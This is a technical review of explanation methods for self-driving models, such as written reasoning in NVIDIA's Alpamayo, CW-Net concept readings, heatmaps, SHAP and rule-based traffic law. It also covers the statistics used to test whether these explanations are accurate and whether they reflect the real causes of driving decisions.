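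Alpamayo 2 Edge saves time by not writing explanations for driving it treats as routine. This is sensible for passengers but awkward for engineers, because if the car stops for no visible reason at a moment the model treated as routine, the log will contain no explanation for the kind of event engineers most need explained.

### Where these models are in use

In its fact sheet, NVIDIA describes the models it had published by August 2026 as "teachers" that run in data centres. Developers use them to train smaller models for the car, and NVIDIA expected the first production vehicles with these smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027. It also warns against treating the 600,000 downloads of Alpamayo as evidence of deployment.

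That conflicts with a January report by Electrek from the CES trade show. The report named the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first production car with NVIDIA's full driving software, including Alpamayo's reasoning, and gave the first quarter of 2026 for the US launch. The fact sheet is later and more specific, so the CLA cannot safely be cited as a car on sale that produces written reasoning. Mercedes-Benz confirms that it worked with NVIDIA to develop its city driving assistance for Western markets. It works with Momenta in China and has added Wayve as a partner for a new model.

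The largest known order is from the ride-hailing company Bolt, which has chosen NVIDIA's Alpamayo Stack for at least 25,000 Lucid robotaxis in Europe (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software*). The software combines a reasoning model with conventional perception and planning. The programme is due to start in Madrid in 2027 with cars that collect data and carry no riders. This first stage still needs regulatory approval.

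Other companies have moved faster with related models. The Chinese carmaker XPeng began the full rollout of its second-generation vision-language-action system on 22 September, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026). *小鹏披露第二代VLA进展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports tests in Germany, the Netherlands and France since July, with the first deliveries outside China apparently due in the first half of 2027. The article covers perception, decisions and vehicle control but mentions no written reasons. A model of this type can process language internally without producing text for anyone to read, so the label "vision-language-action" does not show that a car explains its decisions.

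Wayve has begun autonomous rides in London with Uber, according to *Wayve and Uber launch autonomous rides in London* (Leggett, 2026). This does not mean that passengers see anything like LINGO's commentary.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to promote written reasoning. The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* points out that the company gives the model away and sells the in-car chips that run the smaller versions. The article also describes the explanations as a regulatory strategy, because a car that can explain a swerve should be easier to certify and defend. This holds only if the explanation gives the actual reason for the swerve.

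### Highlighted regions of the image

An image explanation marks the parts of a camera picture that mattered most, often as a heatmap with warm colours over those parts. It needs no vocabulary, so it can mark an object that nobody thought to name. But it shows only a location, so a viewer who sees a bright patch over a cyclist can't tell whether the network was responding to the bicycle, the rider's direction or the kerb behind them.

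Some heatmaps come from attention, a mechanism many networks use to weight some parts of their input more than others. Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model*, combine attention with a fixed list of reasons. Their network takes one image from a dashboard camera and extracts features at several scales, so that it can register both a distant traffic light and a nearby lorry. One attention step then weights the kinds of feature, and another weights the places in the image.

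The network uses the weighted features to assign a probability to each of four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. It then passes these four probabilities, along with the features, to a second output, which assigns probabilities to 21 reasons such as "Traffic light is green" or "Obstacle: rider". The network reports every action and reason with a probability above 50%.

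The network settles on an action before it computes the reasons, which is the reverse of Alpamayo's order. Hosseini Azad and colleagues argue that software has to know a decision before it can explain it, and earlier models of this kind generated reasons without that information. The argument is reasonable, but this order makes the reasons post-hoc. The network can also learn which reasons usually accompany an action. If most stops in the training data were for traffic lights, it could guess "traffic light" from the word "stop" alone.

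To discourage right actions with wrong reasons, they propose a score called Joint F1, which gives credit only when both are correct. They list 33 acceptable pairs of actions and reasons. For instance, "solid line on the left" is acceptable both for moving forward and for stopping, presumably because it explains why the car did not turn left. But it doesn't explain why the car stopped instead of driving on, which a person in the car would want to know.

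The attention weights affect the action because the network multiplies its features by them before computing the action. But a large weight only means that the network passed on a lot of information from that part of the image. Later layers may discard that information or count it against the chosen action, and the heatmap would look the same.

Newer models that write out their reasoning also produce image explanations. Alpamayo 2 Super can draw boxes around the objects it mentions when it answers a question about a scene. On NVIDIA's internal test, the overlap between its boxes and the correct ones averaged 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.17 for the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL. A box can help a reviewer check a sentence by showing which of three parked vans it refers to, but it isn't evidence that the van affected the car's path.

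### Dividing the credit between causes

Feature attribution measures how much each part of the input influences a network's output by changing the input and observing how the output changes. The best-known method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are parts of the input, such as regions of an image, and the payout is the network's output, such as its score for stopping.

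SHAP adds the regions one at a time to an input from which all of them are missing, and records how much the score changes with each addition. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S is the set of regions added before region i, v is the network's score with only those regions present, and φᵢ is region i's share of the credit. The shares always add up to the total change in the score.

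Suppose a car faces a red light and a stopped vehicle, and either one alone would make it stop. The stopping score is 0 with neither present and 1 with one or both. If SHAP adds the light first, the light gets a credit of 1 and the vehicle 0. Adding the vehicle first reverses the credits, so each averages 0.5.

This division is fair but easy to misread. Removing only the light would change nothing, because the vehicle is still there, but an engineer who sees 0.5 for the light might expect the car to stop less readily without it. A SHAP value summarises many hypothetical scenes and may not predict the result of any single test.

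The method also has to replace the missing region with something, such as grey, a blur or plausible road. A grey patch in the shape of a pedestrian is unlike anything in the training data, so the network may react to the patch itself. Different replacements can give different explanations of the same decision.

SHAP is also too slow to explain decisions from camera images in real time. Twenty regions give 1,048,576 combinations. At 29 milliseconds each, the time NVIDIA's model needs without text, running them one after another would take more than eight hours. In practice, software samples a few hundred combinations and estimates the rest, but even 300 runs would take almost nine seconds, which limits SHAP on camera images to examining logs after a drive.

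Computing contributions could be much faster on a concept layer. CW-Net's scorer has only eight or ten inputs, which give 256 or 1,024 combinations, and each run uses only the small final network. That is probably fast enough to show each concept's contribution on a live display.

### Explanations from logs and traffic law

Self-driving cars record a lot of data that people can read directly, such as speed, the distance to nearby objects, the state of traffic lights and the path the planner chose. A decision tree can turn such a log into explanations. To explain braking, for example, the learning algorithm finds the yes-or-no question that best separates moments when the car braked from moments when it did not. It then splits each group in the same way until nearly all the moments in a group are of one kind.

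The result is a decision tree, which can be read as a flow chart. For one stop, the explanation might be that the car braked because an object was within two metres of its path and the car was moving faster than 10 kilometres per hour. A person can follow this without training in machine learning, and the software needs only a few comparisons to produce it. The tree also shows engineers which measurement would have to change for the decision to change.

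Unless the tree drives the car, it explains only its own predictions of what the planner will do. Developers usually report how often the tree and the planner agree, but this figure can mislead. If a planner brakes hard in 1% of recorded moments, a tree that never predicts hard braking can still agree with it 99% of the time, yet it explains none of the hard braking, which matters most.

A tree is also limited to what the log contains. If the log of the cone incident had listed the cone but not the phantom stopped vehicle, a tree trained on repeated stops at that spot could easily have given the cone as the reason for stopping, as the safety driver did.

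Traffic law is another source of explanations, because it already consists of reasons that people accept. Oxford Semantic Technologies, a British software company, and the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella have proposed putting it into machine-readable form. Both have a commercial interest, because Oxford Semantic Technologies sells RDFox, a database that applies logical rules to stored facts, and Forvia Hella sells electronics to carmakers.

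In a rule-based system, perception software supplies facts, such as "the light for this lane is red" and "the stop line is ahead of the car". Under one rule, if both are true, the car must not cross the line. The software applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to its facts and repeats until nothing new follows. To explain a conclusion, it lists the rules and facts that led to it. An investigator could check each step against traffic law, whereas no neural network provides a comparable list of steps.

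Some traffic laws are hard to encode as rules. A stop line is easy, but traffic codes also require drivers to keep a safe distance or show due care, and someone has to turn such phrases into numbers. Exceptions are even harder. For example, a police officer may wave the car through a red light, or the car may have to cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. A rule engine that lacks the relevant exception will reach the wrong conclusion and still explain it clearly and completely. The same will happen if the perception system mistakes a green light for a red one.

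How faithful the explanation is depends on how the system uses the rules. If they only annotate the log, they show whether a manoeuvre was legal, but the neural planner may have chosen it for other reasons. Rules that reject illegal trajectories before the car moves give the true reason for each rejection, but they can't explain why the planner preferred one legal path to another, and most of the puzzling behaviour in Motional's tests, such as stopping beside a cone on an open track, broke no obvious rule.

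### The methods compared

No method in the table is both free to describe anything and certain to reflect the decision. CW-Net's main design and rules that block a path are the most certain to reflect it, but both depend on a vocabulary that people wrote in advance. Written reasoning has the widest vocabulary, but among methods that feed into the path, it offers the weakest guarantee that the explanation reflects the decision.

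The realistic options for a person supervising a car are concept readings and short sentences. An engineer working from logs has time for the slower methods and would benefit from combining them, for instance by taking a possible cause from a sentence and checking it with attribution.

| Method | Who can read it | How fast it comes | Does the decision depend on it? | Labelling it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
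| Concept layer, CW-Net's main design | Drivers and engineers, after a short introduction | Within the planning cycle, with almost no added delay | Yes, the scorer receives nothing else | Concept labels for 500,000 or 3 million scenarios |
| Concept layer, parallel variant | The same people | The same | No | The same |
| Written reasoning, as in Alpamayo | Anyone who has time to read it | About 70 milliseconds for 40 tokens on a workstation card; slower hardware in a car | Possibly: the text feeds into the path, but so do the images | Hundreds of thousands to millions of written explanations, about a tenth of them human-verified in the first model |
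| Attention heatmap | Anyone can see where it points; interpreting it takes an engineer | With the decision | Partly: the weights affect it, but later layers can override them | None beyond the driving data |
| Fixed list of reasons, as in Hosseini Azad and colleagues | Anyone | Just after the action, in the same run of the network | No | Labels for 21 reasons on each training image |
| SHAP on camera images | Engineers | Seconds to hours | No, but it measures the network's response to changed inputs | None |
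| Decision tree over logs | Anyone, if the tree is small | Almost at once after training | No, unless the tree drives the car | None by hand, but the log must contain the real cause |
| Machine-readable traffic law | Lawyers, investigators and engineers; drivers if someone rewrites it in plain words | Quickly for a small set of rules | Only if the rules can block a path | No labelled examples, but experts must encode the law and its exceptions |

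## Measuring whether an explanation describes the road correctly

Concept readings and short sentences both describe the road, so researchers can check them against recorded drives without knowing how the planner works.

### Counting right and wrong reports

Developers first set aside recorded drives that the network never trains on. Annotators then label each sample from those drives, for example by marking whether a pedestrian was close. They need precise definitions to label consistently. Kenny and colleagues define "Close to another vehicle" as within three metres, but they describe the pedestrian concept only as being close to a pedestrian, so it is unclear how to label a pedestrian eight metres away.

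Written explanations need an extra step because one sentence can contain several claims. "Slowing for the cyclist beside the parked van" is right only if there is a cyclist, there is a parked van, and the cyclist is beside the van. The annotator has to check each claim and note anything important the sentence left out.

Software then compares the reports with the labels and counts the true reports, the false reports and the missed cases:

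precision = true reports / (true reports + false reports)

recall = true reports / (true reports + missed cases)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all samples, with or without the concept, that the detector gets right.

An engineer who reviews only the alarms can measure precision but not recall, because the missed cases are in recordings that nobody looked at. Similarly, Keser (2023) notes in *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception* that an automatic checker running only when a network detects something can catch false detections but not misses.

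Kenny and colleagues tested CW-Net on 5% of each dataset. They report a mean precision of 23%, recall of 77%, accuracy of 54% and F1 of 0.31, the same averages as in the tables of their 2024 preprint. F1 varied widely between concepts. It was zero for "Close to cyclist" and 0.82 for "Slow". The score for "Slow" is perhaps high because every candidate path already contains its own speeds.

### Why rare concepts produce so many false reports

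Kenny and colleagues report a precision of 0.03, a recall of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.44 for "Close to pedestrian" in the preprint. These figures are enough to calculate how rare pedestrians were in the test data.

Let p be the share of samples with a pedestrian close by. The detector catches 0.84p and misses 0.16p. If only 3% of its reports are right, there are 97 false reports for every three true ones, or about 27.2p. False reports and misses together make up 27.3p, and they must equal the 56% of samples that the detector got wrong. So p is about 2%. In 10,000 samples, that gives:

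| | Pedestrian close | No pedestrian close | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 172 | 5,567 | 5,739 |
| Not reported | 33 | 4,228 | 4,261 |
| Total | 205 | 9,795 | 10,000 |

These counts are approximate because the published figures are rounded. The preprint's F1 of 0.07 is consistent with a precision closer to 0.035. At that precision, there would be about 240 real cases, with about 200 of them caught, and the number of false reports would hardly change.

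The detector raises an alarm in 84% of samples with a pedestrian and 57% of samples without one. Samples without a pedestrian are 48 times as common, so false alarms far outnumber true ones, and the published precision is 3%. On 5,000 samples of each kind, the same detector would raise 4,200 true alarms and about 2,840 false ones, for a precision of 60%. A developer could therefore raise the published precision just by changing the mix of test samples.

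The detector's precision is low partly because pedestrians are rare, but also because it gives false alarms in 57% of ordinary samples. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a pedestrian only from about 2% to 3%. If the false-alarm rate were 5%, precision would be 26% even with pedestrians this rare. For half the alarms to be right, the rate would have to fall below 1.8%.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it is for a decision tree that never predicts hard braking. A detector that never reported a pedestrian would be right in 98% of samples, while CW-Net is right in 44%.

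### What a reading of 80% should mean

A driver who sees "Close to pedestrian: 80%" on CW-Net's dashboard will probably assume that a pedestrian is nearby in about eight out of ten such cases. The detector is calibrated if its percentages match real frequencies in this way. To test this, researchers collect the held-out samples with readings near 80%, count how many contain a nearby pedestrian, and repeat the count for every other range of readings.

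Kenny and colleagues report no calibration test, but their precision figures suggest that the readings were poorly calibrated. With calibrated readings, alarms above a 50% threshold would be right more than half the time, but the pedestrian alarms were right about 3% of the time. Unless the test counted readings of just a few per cent as alarms, many of the readings must have been far too high. The focal loss used in training may have contributed, because it does not simply reward the network for matching real frequencies.

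Developers can correct a miscalibrated display by replacing each reading with the frequency they observed in held-out data. If pedestrians were present in 3% of the samples with readings near 80%, the display would show 3%. This calibrates the readings but doesn't make the detector any better at distinguishing samples with pedestrians from samples without them. A display that always showed 2% would be well calibrated on this test data, but the driver couldn't use it to tell when a pedestrian was more likely to be present.

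In CW-Net, a display corrected this way would no longer show what the planner was responding to, because the scorer acts on the original value. In the cone incident, a driver who saw 3% instead of a high reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" might never have suspected that the planner was braking for a vehicle that wasn't there. An engineer's display could show both the value the planner used and how often such a value is right, with each number labelled.

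### Choosing when to raise an alarm

A system that turns readings into warnings also needs a threshold. Lowering it catches more real cases but adds false alarms. With calibrated readings, developers can set it from the costs of the two errors:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If missing a pedestrian is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn when it estimates at least a 5% chance that a pedestrian is there. This calculation doesn't work if the estimates are uncalibrated, so developers then have to compare thresholds on recorded drives. They should measure accuracy on different drives, because a threshold chosen on the test data will partly fit patterns specific to those drives.

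For their online study, Kenny and colleagues used thresholds of 50% for "Approaching stopped vehicle" and "Close to pedestrian", and 94% for "Close to another vehicle". They derived these thresholds from the track tests, in which they had compared the readings with the car's speed. Such thresholds may be suitable for predicting when the car will stop, but they don't show how high a reading must be for a vehicle to probably be there.

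*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the trade-off between precision and the share of cases caught for another kind of warning. Its monitor uses a planner's internal numbers and predictions to estimate whether the planned path will come within a metre of another road user, which was true of 7–8% of the samples. For the planner UniAD, the better version of the monitor had a precision of 93% at a threshold that caught 30% of these cases, 63% when it caught half, and 37% when it caught 70%.

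They also counted whole episodes, which are closer to what a driver would experience. For UniAD, the monitor caught 69% of dangerous episodes at one false alarm a minute and 84% at two. This measure can also mislead, because at a very low threshold neighbouring alarms merge into one long alarm, so the false alarm count can fall even though the system is warning almost constantly.

### Why thousands of frames may be only a few observations

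A measured recall of 80% comes from a limited number of recordings, so it needs a confidence interval. The standard calculation assumes that samples are independent, but consecutive frames aren't. Frames a tenth of a second apart show the same pedestrian in almost the same light, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

Suppose a test contains 100 encounters with pedestrians, each lasting 100 frames, and the detector is right in 80% of the 10,000 frames. The width of the interval depends on how alike the frames in each encounter are. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the detector's results on the frames are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. With m frames per encounter:

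effective number of observations = total frames / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

| Frames within an encounter | Effective observations | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10,000 | 79.2–80.8% |
| Partly alike (ρ = 0.5) | 198 | 74.4–85.6% |
| All alike (ρ = 1) | 100 | 72.2–87.8% |

If the frames are all alike, the correct interval is ten times as wide as the one that treats them as independent. Recording each encounter at twice the frame rate would double the number of frames without adding information.

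Researchers can allow for this without estimating ρ by resampling whole drives or scenes, a method called a cluster bootstrap. Xiong and colleagues had 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. They drew 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, kept all the evaluated frames from each, and recalculated the results. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. UniAD's precision was 63%, with an interval from 41% to 88%. A ten-point difference between two detectors on these scenes could easily be due to chance.

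The effect is sometimes smaller. *Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) tested video models on 27,000 trials from 704 household videos. Resampling by video widened the intervals by a factor of up to 2.12. For the most affected result, the 27,000 trials gave only as much information as about 6,000 independent ones.

Scenes from the same drive can also depend on each other because they share weather and streets. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving benchmarks, therefore calculates two intervals for a change in score, one by resampling scenes and the other by resampling whole driving logs. It treats the change as supported only if both intervals exclude zero in the same direction and it also passes a separate significance test. Four of the changes it examined had log-based intervals that included zero.

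The number of independent recordings can be very small. *Language2Drive* (2026), a test of whether driving models follow instructions, resamples 19 original recordings for one of its datasets. Recordings are the right unit to resample, but 19 are too few to give a reliable confidence interval.

Resampling also fails to show uncertainty when a detector never succeeds. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) tests models that watch driving video and alert the user, and it resamples by session. StreamForest scored 0.0, and its interval ran from 0.0 to 0.0 because resampling a set of failures produces only failures. The true score could still be above zero. A detector that catches one cyclist in four will miss ten in a row about 6% of the time. The strength of the evidence from CW-Net's zero for cyclists therefore depends on how many separate cyclists the test data contained.

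Dependence also affects how developers should set test data aside. If they pick 5% of samples at random, many will be near-copies of training samples from the same drive, and the detector will look better than it is. Kenny and colleagues report holding out 5% of their data for testing, but don't say whether they held out whole drives.

### Attaching an error rate to each answer

Precision and recall describe a detector's past results. Conformal prediction is a method for keeping the error rate over a series of new answers at a chosen level, such as 10%. According to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026), Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s. Developers can apply it to an existing detector without retraining.

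For a yes-or-no concept, the method can return "yes", "no" or both, which amounts to "unsure". Developers first run the detector on labelled calibration samples and give each one a score for how badly the detector did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) sets out the standard rule for the cut-off. With n calibration samples and an acceptable error rate α, the cut-off is the score at this position, counting from the smallest:

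position = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 samples and an error rate of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps any answer to which the detector gives a probability of at least 30%. When the detector gives "yes" a probability of 80%, the system displays "yes", because "no" has only 20%. At 10% it displays "no", and at 50% it keeps both answers and displays "unsure".

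The guarantee is that the answers kept will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. It holds even if the detector's percentages are badly calibrated, but it has three weaknesses for this use.

The first is that the guarantee holds only on average across all samples. If pedestrians are close in only 2% of them, a system that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time and meet the guarantee while missing every close pedestrian. Developers can prevent this by setting separate cut-offs for samples with and without pedestrians, so that the guarantee holds for each group.

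A weak detector can then meet the guarantee only by returning "unsure" very often. At its tested threshold, CW-Net's pedestrian detector correctly returns "no" for 43% of ordinary samples but misses 16% of pedestrians. To cut misses to 10%, it would have to return "no" less often, so for at most 43% of ordinary samples. It could wrongly return "yes" for at most another 10%, which leaves at least 47% as "unsure".

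An answer of "unsure" always counts as correct, so the overall error rate also understates how often definite answers are wrong. If a system is unsure half the time and wrong 10% of the time overall, 20% of its definite answers are wrong. The error rate among definite answers is more relevant to a driver. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses conformal prediction to provide error guarantees for classifiers that may decline to answer.

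Finally, the guarantee assumes that the calibration samples and the new sample are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. A thousand frames from one drive are not exchangeable with a frame from the next drive. As with confidence intervals, developers need samples from separate drives or encounters. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% takes at least nine, and 1% takes at least 99, which may be hard to collect for a rare concept.

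### A new city, or rain

Moving a car to a new city can change what its detector's readings mean, even if the detector works as well as before. If pedestrians are close in 10% of samples there instead of 2%, precision rises from 3% to 14% with the same recall and false-alarm rate. Percentages that developers calibrated in the old city would then be too low, and in a place with fewer pedestrians they would be too high.

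Rain can affect the detector itself, for instance if wet lenses and reflections make it miss people. If a conformal system's cut-off allowed 10% errors in dry weather, but 25% of scores exceed it in rain, the error rate in rain is 25%, and the display will not show the increase.

Tests of conformal prediction under changed conditions have had mixed results. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) predicts regions that should contain a road user's future path 90% of the time. It sized the regions using slow traffic from the nuScenes driving dataset. They contained 89.7% of paths in similar traffic and 99.8% in faster traffic. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness, because the regions never missed too many paths. But the regions were too large for faster traffic, rather than too small, only because that traffic was easier to predict.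 Regions sized on fast traffic could well be too small for slow traffic. Overly large regions are also a problem, because they can make a clear road look blocked.

In a second test, on pedestrians, coverage averaged 90.9% across five scenes that the model had not trained on, but the test used half the data from each scene to reset the cut-off. The result is encouraging for a company that can label data in each new city before relying on the readings, but it doesn't show that an old cut-off will work there. The paper argues that the guarantee needs exchangeable data but not identical distributions. Exchangeable samples always have the same distribution, so this argument can't justify using an old cut-off.

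*When Environments Shift* (2026) states that the guarantees "collapse" when conditions change, and proposes a way to adjust without collecting new labels. While running, the system measures a condition such as traffic density, generates artificial data for that density, and recalibrates on it. The method kept a simulated vehicle or robot safe under several kinds of change. It relies on the generated data being realistic and the system being able to measure the change. Traffic density is easier to measure than an unfamiliar style of junction.

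Kenny and colleagues also take it as a sign of robustness that the distribution of CW-Net's readings did not differ significantly between the private track and public roads in Las Vegas, even though the tests took place more than a year apart, on different cars with different software. This result shows only that high and low readings were about as common in both places. It doesn't show that the readings were right, since a detector that produced random numbers would pass the same test. If Las Vegas had more vehicles and pedestrians nearby than the track, an accurate detector's readings should have changed. To find out whether CW-Net was as accurate in Las Vegas, the researchers would have to label a sample of the recordings made there and compare precision and recall with those from the track.

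### Can a badly detected concept still be informative?

According to Kenny and colleagues, a concept detected with low accuracy can reveal a gap in what the planner has learned. The near-zero cyclist reading on the track is consistent with this.

In the preprint's test, the cyclist detector was 21% accurate. Since cyclists are rare, nearly all of its errors must have been false reports. A detector that behaved this way on the track would have shown a high cyclist reading most of the time, and the driver might have concluded that the car had noticed the cyclist. Instead, the reading was low, which made the driver more careful. Different thresholds or differences between the track and the test data might explain this, but the test scores alone did not predict how the display would fail.

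The preprint also suggests that too few training examples or the focal loss may have caused the poor cyclist score. An engineer could fix either problem just by retraining the classifier, but would have to change the planner to fix a missing input.

Their reply is harder to apply to "close to another vehicle", which also had poor precision. The planner has to drive around nearby vehicles, so it almost certainly receives their positions. Precision also falls when a concept is rare, however well the planner represents it.

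Engineers could check for a missing input more directly by adding a cyclist to a recorded scene and comparing the planner's internal numbers before and after. If none of the numbers change, the planner cannot respond to the cyclist, and no classifier could detect the cyclist from them. If some do change, the engineers could train a larger classifier on more examples. A large improvement in accuracy would show that the planner already had the information and the original classifier failed to detect it.

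## Testing whether an explanation gives the real cause of a decision

Labelled recordings can show that a pedestrian was near the car when the display reported one, but not that the car slowed because of the pedestrian. To establish the cause, researchers have to compare the explanation with the planner's behaviour. The weakest test checks whether the two change together. Stronger tests remove part of the input, force a concept or a sentence to change, or alter the real road.

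CW-Net's main design settles part of the question by construction. For heatmaps, written reasoning and the parallel variant of CW-Net, everything depends on testing.

### Readings that change with the car's speed

In a correlation test, researchers record the explanation and the car's behaviour without intervening, then calculate how closely the two are related. Kenny and colleagues did this for two concepts. Across 5,545 data points, the reading for "Close to another vehicle" correlated with the car's speed, and the fitted relationship predicted when the car would stop and start near the pick-up zone. When the reading for "Approaching stopped vehicle" jumped above 50%, the car tended to slow down (n = 50).

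The test holds nothing fixed, so a third factor could affect both the reading and the speed. For example, vehicles often park near pick-up zones, so a planner that stopped for the zones would also tend to stop near parked cars. The reading would then correlate with speed even if parked cars had no effect on the planner. This is a real possibility here because these readings came from the parallel variant.

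The causation could also be reversed, because CW-Net computes each reading from both the scene and a candidate path. A reading may therefore rise partly because the chosen path already includes braking. A peak shortly before the car stops doesn't rule this out, since the path covers the next few seconds.

A lack of correlation can be just as hard to interpret. Chembu and colleagues compared 13 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between how well they answered causal questions and how far their paths were from the recorded ones. They conclude that language and planning are decoupled. But with only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.62 to 0.48, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong relationship in either direction. Comparing models also can't show whether a particular sentence affected a particular path.

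### Covering what the explanation highlights

To test a heatmap, researchers can cover the region it highlights, keep the network and the rest of the image the same, and measure how much the steering changes.

Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *SPHINX* as part of a system that looks for a driving model's weaknesses and generates simulated scenarios to correct them. The explanation method CRAFT breaks down the model's internal numbers into visual concepts and marks where each one appears in the image. The researchers covered the most strongly highlighted regions in a 13-frame steering sequence and reran the model. As a control, they covered the same number of randomly placed patches.

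Covering the highlighted regions clearly changed the steering, mostly in the early and middle frames, while the random patches left it almost unchanged. Do and colleagues conclude that the highlighted regions contain information "causally necessary" for the decision.

The evidence supports only the much narrower claim that covering these regions in one sequence changed the steering more than covering random ones. The researchers give no effect sizes or significance test. Neighbouring frames are so alike that 13 of them amount to little more than one observation, and they provide almost no evidence about other manoeuvres. Even within this sequence, covering the regions barely changed the steering around the eighth keyframe, where the car turned hardest. The researchers attribute that turn to the overall shape of the scene, which would mean the highlighted regions were not necessary at that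 point.

The control was also weak, because random patches often land on sky or buildings. A stronger control would cover something equally conspicuous that the heatmap did not highlight, such as a parked car.

Covering a region can also fail to reveal a real cause. In the SHAP example with the red light and the stopped vehicle, covering only one of them does not change the decision, so an engineer who covered each in turn could wrongly dismiss both.

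### The objection that masked images are unnatural

As with the grey patches in SHAP, a network may react to the mask itself and not to the loss of what was underneath.

Random patches partly control for the effect of unnatural images. They look unnatural too, so if strangeness alone changed the steering, they should also change it. But a patch in the lane may disrupt the steering more than one in the sky, because it can look like an obstacle.

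It is better to remove the object realistically. Manalu and colleagues compared three editing methods that erase an object and fill in the background. Five people rated the results, and ObjectClear, which also removes shadows and reflections, did best, averaging 4.61 out of 5 against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. The researchers excluded scenes where signs of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. They produced edited scenes for 157 objects named as reasons in Alpamayo-1.5's explanations, 164 in Alpamayo-R1's and 104 in those of a third model, AutoVLA.

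This answers most of the objection, though a network may still detect traces of editing that people miss. The researchers don't report how many of the new paths contradicted the new text, so the result is less precise than the method.

Another way to avoid unnatural test images is to swap in real ones from a different drive. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes its reasoning before its path, then replaced its camera images with a contradictory scene. Its driving score over three seconds hardly changed, from 92.6 to 92.4 out of 100. This shows that the model was barely using its cameras, and strange-looking images can't explain the result because the replacements looked natural.

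They also trained a version without camera images or written reasoning, and it scored 92.9. Retraining avoids the objection because the new model learns to plan without the missing input. However, it shows only that a planner can manage without images, not whether a particular planner uses them.

### Forcing a concept or a sentence to change

A more direct test changes the explanation and keeps the scene the same. In CW-Net's main design, an engineer could take a logged stop, lower the value for "Approaching stopped vehicle" on every candidate path, keep the other values fixed and rerun the scorer. If the planner then selected a path that kept the car moving, that value was decisive. The engineer could still be wrong about what the value represented, because a concept value can contain information that its name does not describe. The altered combination of values may also never occur on the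 road.

To test written reasoning, researchers edit the text and have the model produce a new path from the same images and motion history. Manalu and colleagues tested four models by deleting the text, replacing it with meaningless filler, or changing the decision it stated. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also paraphrased each text and subtracted the shift this caused. The table shows the average remaining shift in metres for three of the models on 349 recorded driving events.

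| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.22 | under 0.01 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Blank the cameras, for comparison | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA's path depends more on whether normal text is present than on the text's content. Results were similar for the fourth model, ORION, on another dataset, where changing the decision in the text had no more effect than a paraphrase.

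AutoVLA also shows why correlation is weak evidence of cause. On that other dataset, its path ended on the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes. But inserting a decision from another scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than a paraphrase did. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same driving instruction and images.

Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Changing the decision stated in its text changes its path, but deleting the text has almost no effect, perhaps because the images already supply the same decision. A false sentence can therefore change the path even when the true one wasn't needed, so this test doesn't show that the model's own text influenced the path on an ordinary drive.

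Alpamayo-R1 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-1.5 but, according to Manalu and colleagues, did not go through the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 received. It responds much less than Alpamayo-1.5 to negated or inserted decisions. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the link between text and path, but two models are too few to be sure.

Manalu and colleagues use too harsh a comparison when they call the link weak. They note that even the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5 is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, but a model that fully followed a change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might move its path by only a metre, much less than if it lost its camera input. The measure also ignores direction, so it would count a path that moved the wrong way as a response. Counting how often the path changed to match the new text would be more informative.

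Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 contradictory texts in a single scene, and its path did not change. This is compatible with the average shifts in the table, because those averages could include many scenes with no change.

Song and colleagues found that the decision stated in the reasoning had even less influence on driving in the model they had trained. They replaced that decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and the model's score fell from 92.56 to 92.39. In simulation, where each choice affected what happened next, the score fell from 92.38 to 92.17. A model that followed the substituted decisions should have driven much worse.

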